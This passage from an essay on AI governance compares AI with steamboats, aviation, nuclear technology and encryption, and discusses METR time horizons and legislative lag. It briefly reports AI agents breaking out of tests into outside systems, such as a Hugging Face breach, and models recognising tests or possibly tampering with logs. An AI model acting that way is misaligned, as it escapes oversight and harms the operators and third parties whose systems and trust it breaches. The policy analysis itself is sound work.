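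Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *β* measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *t* equal to *h* gives a probability of one half, so the horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is about 274 times as long, or slightly more than eight doublings in three years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months.

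If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold during a two-year Congress, and if it doubles every seven months, about 11-fold. At either rate, even legislators who start the term with an accurate idea of what AI can do will have an outdated one by the end.

The measure has serious limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent results by up to 20 percent. The measure is also based on a 50 percent success rate, which would be poor performance in a job. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a person for two working days.

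### A century in a decade, or decades of adoption

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. The human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, as companies buy more chips and use them more efficiently. AI still contributes little compared with people, but once it contributes as much, the total will grow at something like AI's rate, and discoveries will come much faster. Laboratory experiments and factories will slow this down, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a large acceleration would remain.

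If change came ten times faster than usual, institutions would not speed up to match. The 44 months Europe took to get from ChatGPT's release to enforcement would then contain as much change as 37 ordinary years. On that view, AI's lag in the table looks short only because it is measured in calendar time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Factory owners took almost 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers around it. In hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous, caution and existing rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have time to adapt and should use it to build resilience, the ability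 to withstand and recover from accidents, rather than to restrict who can have powerful models.

Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without more people downloading the software. The extra work was evidently being held up somewhere between the programmer and the customer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

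MacAskill and Moorhouse can cite METR's results and developments inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even if it is right, it covers only AI research, and there is little sign yet of a similar acceleration in medicine or energy.

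The Hugging Face breach challenges the reassuring part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that slow adoption gives governments time to respond. This is true only if the harm comes from adoption, and in July it came from a model that no customer had ever used. They could fairly reply that this was an ordinary security failure, and that Hugging Face's recovery and the companies' tighter controls show the kind of resilience they recommend. But that reply holds only if the next escaped agent does as little damage.

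Governments therefore probably have more time for some AI laws than for others. Rules on hiring software or medical devices can follow adoption, and Europe's postponement of such rules until 2027 and 2028 may do little harm. Rules on testing, security and the internal use of frontier models have to keep up with development inside the companies, but most laws in force do not clearly cover a model escaping from a test.

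### Shortening the lag

Legislators can draft a law before they need it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. This head start is the main reason Europe had a law so soon afterwards. The draft covered particular uses of AI but had no rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them. Amending the draft was evidently easier than starting a new one. The FRONTIER Act also developed from an existing draft, which Obernolte and Trahan had published in June, a month before the breach.

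Thresholds can bring new models under an existing law without another vote. The FRONTIER Act would apply to the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. The law would no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous. An agency should therefore be able to change the threshold.

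A badly chosen threshold can add to the lag. The Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing power and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A literal reading would exempt a new system until it has been on sale for a year, unless the department treats it as a version of an older one.

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, are meant to stop outdated rules from surviving as the red flag law did. They might also make it easier to pass a law early, because opponents know it will come up for review. But a deadlocked legislature can let a useful rule lapse. In July 2023 a federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists expired because one senator blocked a renewal that the House had passed by 409 to 1.

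The June draft used a sunset differently, making its ban on certain state AI laws expire after three years. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, which is a much safer default. Even so, 203 state legislators opposed the ban. Three years is also long enough for METR's horizon to double nine times at the recent rate.

Regulators could also use AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. An office with 38 safety specialists cannot easily read 17,600 actions by hand, but a language model could sort them and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. The American drug regulator gave its staff such a model in June 2025. CNN reported the next month that employees had found that it cited studies that did not exist, so someone has to verify its work. A regulator of AI would also have the problem of depending on a model made by a company it supervises.

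AI would do little to shorten delays that legislators choose. More than half of Europe's 44 months was a waiting period set by the Act, which gave companies time to prepare and the AI Office time to hire. The Kill Switch Act would give its department 90 days to write rules, which is probably too little time to write them well. But a legislature could require incident reports immediately and leave the more complicated duties for later. If such a rule had been in force and had clearly covered tests, Virkkunen's office would have been more likely to learn about the summer's incidents before the newspapers did.

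## How can one tell whether a lesson from history applies to AI?

Comparing four years without an American AI law to the 45 years it took to get steamboat inspectors is useful only if AI resembles steamboats in the relevant ways. *Applied History*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns against snap judgements that a situation is "unprecedented" or "just like" a familiar one. Both judgements are common in arguments about AI.

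### Likenesses and differences

In 1986 the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May published *Thinking in Time*, a guide to using history in government. They had seen officials seize on whichever past event came to mind and then rush to act. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes the procedure they recommended instead. Its main steps are:

1. Write down what you know about the present situation, what is unclear and what you are only presuming.
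2. When somebody suggests a precedent, list its likenesses to the present and its differences.
3. Draw a timeline of the issue, and ask who did what and why.
4. Put odds on the outcomes you expect, and ask what new evidence would change your mind.

Neustadt and May called the last of these "Alexander's question". In 1976 Russell Alexander, a public health professor advising the American government on swine flu, asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Nobody pursued the question, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

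According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May's rule of thumb for the second step was to list points in two columns, headed "similar" and "different", and to consult a historian if either had fewer than three.

The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him not to bomb first. They dropped weaker comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Donato admits that it would be simplistic to credit this use of history with ending the crisis. Neustadt and May also chose the example knowing that the crisis had ended well, so it is more useful as an illustration of their method than as evidence that the method works.

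A steamboat and a language model differ in many ways, but a difference matters only if the lesson depends on it. Matching up the parts of the two situations helps, because differences between matching parts tend to stand out, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*. The boat's owner corresponds to the AI company, the inspector to the evaluator and the boiler to the model. An inspector who depends on the owner for pay is a problem in both cases. But a model, unlike a boiler, might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

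A lesson is also easier to test against AI when it states specifically what caused the effect. For example, "steamboats became safer when inspectors no longer depended on owners for their pay and had a test that exposed weak boilers" gives two conditions to look for in AI, while "inspection made steamboats safer" is too vague to test.

### Few cases, picked successes and hindsight

Historical cases are usually too few for statistics. Belfer Center researchers identified 16 occasions in the last 500 years when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Even if these were 16 independent samples of the same process, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would put the risk of war between 48 and 93 percent. The cases are not independent, and most happened before nuclear weapons existed. There is only one history of atomic energy control, so nobody can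 test whether a different American plan in 1946 would have changed the outcome.

One partial remedy is to combine history with other evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses history alongside modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail.

Picking successes makes institutions look better than they are. Suppose 10 of 20 safety agencies worked, and historians wrote about 9 of the successes and 3 of the failures. A reader of all 12 histories would conclude that such agencies work 75 percent of the time instead of 50. Advocates can make this worse by looking only for precedents that support a policy they have already chosen.

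Hindsight makes past decisions look easier than they were. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 may now seem too cautious, because the epidemics they feared never came. They could not have known that, so whether they decided well depends on the evidence they had. The same applies to the experts who found no good grounds to ban leaded petrol in 1926, although their mistake looks obvious today.

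Very large disasters pose a further difficulty, because a catastrophe that destroyed a civilisation would leave nobody to study it. People can look back on 80 years without nuclear war only because none occurred, which may be partly due to luck. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

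### RAND's comparison of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to handle AI the way governments and scientists had handled them. He argues that the right model for AI depends on how dangerous it is, what resources it takes to build, whether there are physical things to control, and whether people agree on the risk.

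| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to safety or security | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Expensive to enter | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement on the risk | Strong | Little risk to agree about at first | Reached around 1979, later lost | Strong in 1975, weaker now |

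An international agency like the one for atomic energy might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. The internet is a better model for AI that poses little risk. The American government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but it left technical standards to engineers, who published their proposals for anyone to discuss. In 1995 it stopped funding its main network and handed the infrastructure to private companies. The engineers did not always do what the government wanted, and once refused a request to change their protocols to help officials intercept messages lawfully.

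Vermeer treats encryption as a warning about the hardest case, AI that is dangerous but cheap to build. In the 1970s academics invented a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency feared that this would make foreign messages harder to read, and tried to limit the research. After a public outcry it talked to universities, and in 1979 they began to work out when a security review was legitimate. That agreement faded as banks and software companies came to need encryption. The government kept restricting exports of the strongest products, but determined foreign users got them anyway and American companies lost sales. Some software also kept a weak "export-grade" option that was still causing security flaws in 2015.

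Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that depends on controlling software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The comparison with encryption is less discouraging for weights that nobody has released. An encryption method can be short enough that activists printed one on T-shirts in the 1990s. A frontier model is an enormous file that is very expensive to produce, so its developer can keep it secret for a while. Once someone publishes or steals it, the comparison becomes much closer.

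Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be a better model for cheap but dangerous AI, since researchers agreed on limits with help from trusted scientific bodies. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, although other researchers had known of his plans. He went to prison for three years. Even the 1975 agreement at Asilomar was less complete than it looked, because the Soviet scientists who joined it came from a country that had already begun a secret programme to apply the new biology to weapons. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject, which makes genetic engineering look easier to govern than it was.

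The same AI ability can also move from one model to another. If a system costs $1 billion to train and the cost halves every year, a system with the same ability will cost about $31 million five years later. Controls suited to the expensive version may only give people time to prepare for the cheap one. CEPH's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop that combined history with backcasting, in which people imagine a future and work out which decisions would lead to it. That seems a sensible way to plan for both versions.

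### Three uses for an imperfect analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds three uses of the analogy that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

History can supply concepts for thinking about AI. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, which gave both a reason not to start a war. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals don't seek dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. The scholars in the review tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

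Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He concluded that AI companies should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind even with wartime secrecy, leaving little time for that work.

Finally, history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Officials in 1946 seriously considered giving an international body control of the world's uranium, so a similar proposal for AI chips is harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

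Hatz is right that all three can be useful, but the warnings require a closer similarity between the past technology and AI than the other two do. Ord's warning applies only if AI secrets leak about as easily as bomb secrets did. Scholars who say that an inspection system that worked for uranium would fail for software are instead relying on the differences between the two. A radical plan from 1946 can widen the discussion, but it is not evidence that a similar plan would work.

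### Seven features to check

These questions cover the main ways in which AI may differ from older technologies:

1. Is the harm visible, and can anyone trace it? A boiler explosion is obvious, but a flaw in computer code written by AI may go unnoticed for years. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that modern AI systems are often "black boxes", so investigators may not be able to explain a decision even when they can see its result.
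2. Can society recover from a first accident? It can recover from most. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* calls the exceptions "one-way doors", and its examples include the use of AI to make biological weapons.
3. Who can build it? Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model today, but many more may be able to build an equally capable one later.
4. Can anyone recall the copies? A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded.
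5. How fast does it change? A safety rule or a test may be out of date before an agency has finished writing it.
6. Does the public keep its leverage? Strikes and votes have influenced companies and governments that needed people's work or consent.
7. Does the system itself act? An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal, including steps that its developer never intended.

Some of these features can make AI easier to govern. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once, whereas an airline has to repair its aircraft one by one. Few of the difficulties are completely new. Leaded petrol caused harm invisibly, for example, and a modified microbe can copy itself. The seventh feature has the weakest precedent among machines.

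Listing the ways a technology differs from earlier ones can make it seem more unusual than it is. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues that the draft exaggerates how far AI creates unique problems. It approves of the draft's advice to consider marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to that already posed by tools such as search engines. That is a good test for each of the seven features.

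### Six lessons

| Lesson | What it relied on | How AI compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection | Inspectors with no reason to pass a bad boiler, and a test that exposed weak ones | The incentives are similar, but the tests are less reliable and the model may recognise them | Carries over with changes |
| Learning from accidents | Accidents that people could notice, explain and survive | Some harms may be hidden, and a few may be too large to recover from | Carries over with changes |
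| Self-regulation with a backstop | A public authority that could act when an industry tolerated bad conduct | AI companies can also gain from lax rules, though the authority would have to act faster | Carries over |
| Labour's bargaining strength | Employers who lost money when people stopped work | AI may be able to do the strikers' jobs | Doubtful |
| Direct votes | Voters with legal power over what they objected to | A town controls its land, but a company can train its model elsewhere | Carries over with changes |
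| Treaty inspection | Scarce material that inspectors could count, and a fixed amount needed for a bomb | Inspectors could count chips but not copies of a model, and the number of chips needed will probably fall | Doubtful |

The lesson from self-regulation is only that an industry body needs a public authority behind it. This lesson applies to AI because it depends on how companies behave when safety costs them money, and AI does not change that. It is less certain whether AI companies would set up a good body in the first place.

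The lessons from inspection need more adjustment. The rule that inspectors should not depend on the company they inspect applies unchanged to AI, but AI has no equivalent of testing a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluators therefore also need other evidence, such as training records and logs of what a model did in ordinary use.

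The lesson from labour could apply better if AI mostly helps people do their jobs, because employers would still need workers. The lesson from treaty inspection is harder to judge. AI Frontiers objects to the nuclear analogy partly because a country either has a bomb or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually. That difference could make an AI treaty easier to inspect. Hiding 8 kilograms of plutonium may give a country its first bomb, but hiding 1 percent of its chips gives it only slightly more computing power than it admits to having. However, if some level of AI ability would give a country a sudden and decisive lead, even slight cheating near that level could be dangerous.

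### Learning from accidents, step by step

Aviation's system for learning from accidents and near misses works when people notice the event, can find its cause, and survive to fix the problem, and when later aircraft are similar enough for the fix to help.

The first step is to separate what is known from what is not. We know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that the company recovered. It is unclear how many similar incidents have occurred, since the European Commission was still asking in November. *The Historical Parallels Preliminary Reflection* cautions that there may be no "warning shot" before a catastrophically dangerous AI, although many people presume that smaller accidents will come first and give governments time to act.

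AI resembles aviation in at least three ways. Computer logs can record an AI agent's actions much as a flight recorder records a pilot's. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a lesson could reach all of them quickly. Their staff may be reluctant to report mistakes to anyone who can punish them, as pilots were before NASA took over the reporting scheme.

The differences between air accidents and AI incidents matter more than the similarities. An airline soon knows when it has lost an aircraft, but Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing old test runs. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach could reconstruct what the agents did, but accounts of why they did it differed. Unlike a broken engine, an agent might also tamper with the evidence. Major air accident investigations often take one to two years. If an AI investigation took that long, then at the rate of improvement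 METR has measured, the final report might describe a kind of model that companies no longer use.

Recovery depends on the kind of accident. A company can shut down a faulty model on its own computers, and a hospital that loses an AI service can go back to its old procedures if it has kept them. RAND suggests that countries or companies that manage AI risks well could eventually overtake those that developed advanced AI first. But an investigation could not undo the release of a dangerous new virus, and if the virus caused a global catastrophe, any lessons would come too late.

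So the lesson carries over with changes. Companies should search their logs for near misses instead of waiting for an accident, and investigators should publish early findings within weeks. For the few harms that society could not recover from, governments need limits or tests that apply before the first accident.

Alexander's question is what would change this verdict. Aviation's method would look more directly applicable if companies reported incidents for several years and each type of failure became rarer after investigators explained it. The lesson would become doubtful if agents began deleting or falsifying their logs, or if a very serious accident happened without smaller ones before it.
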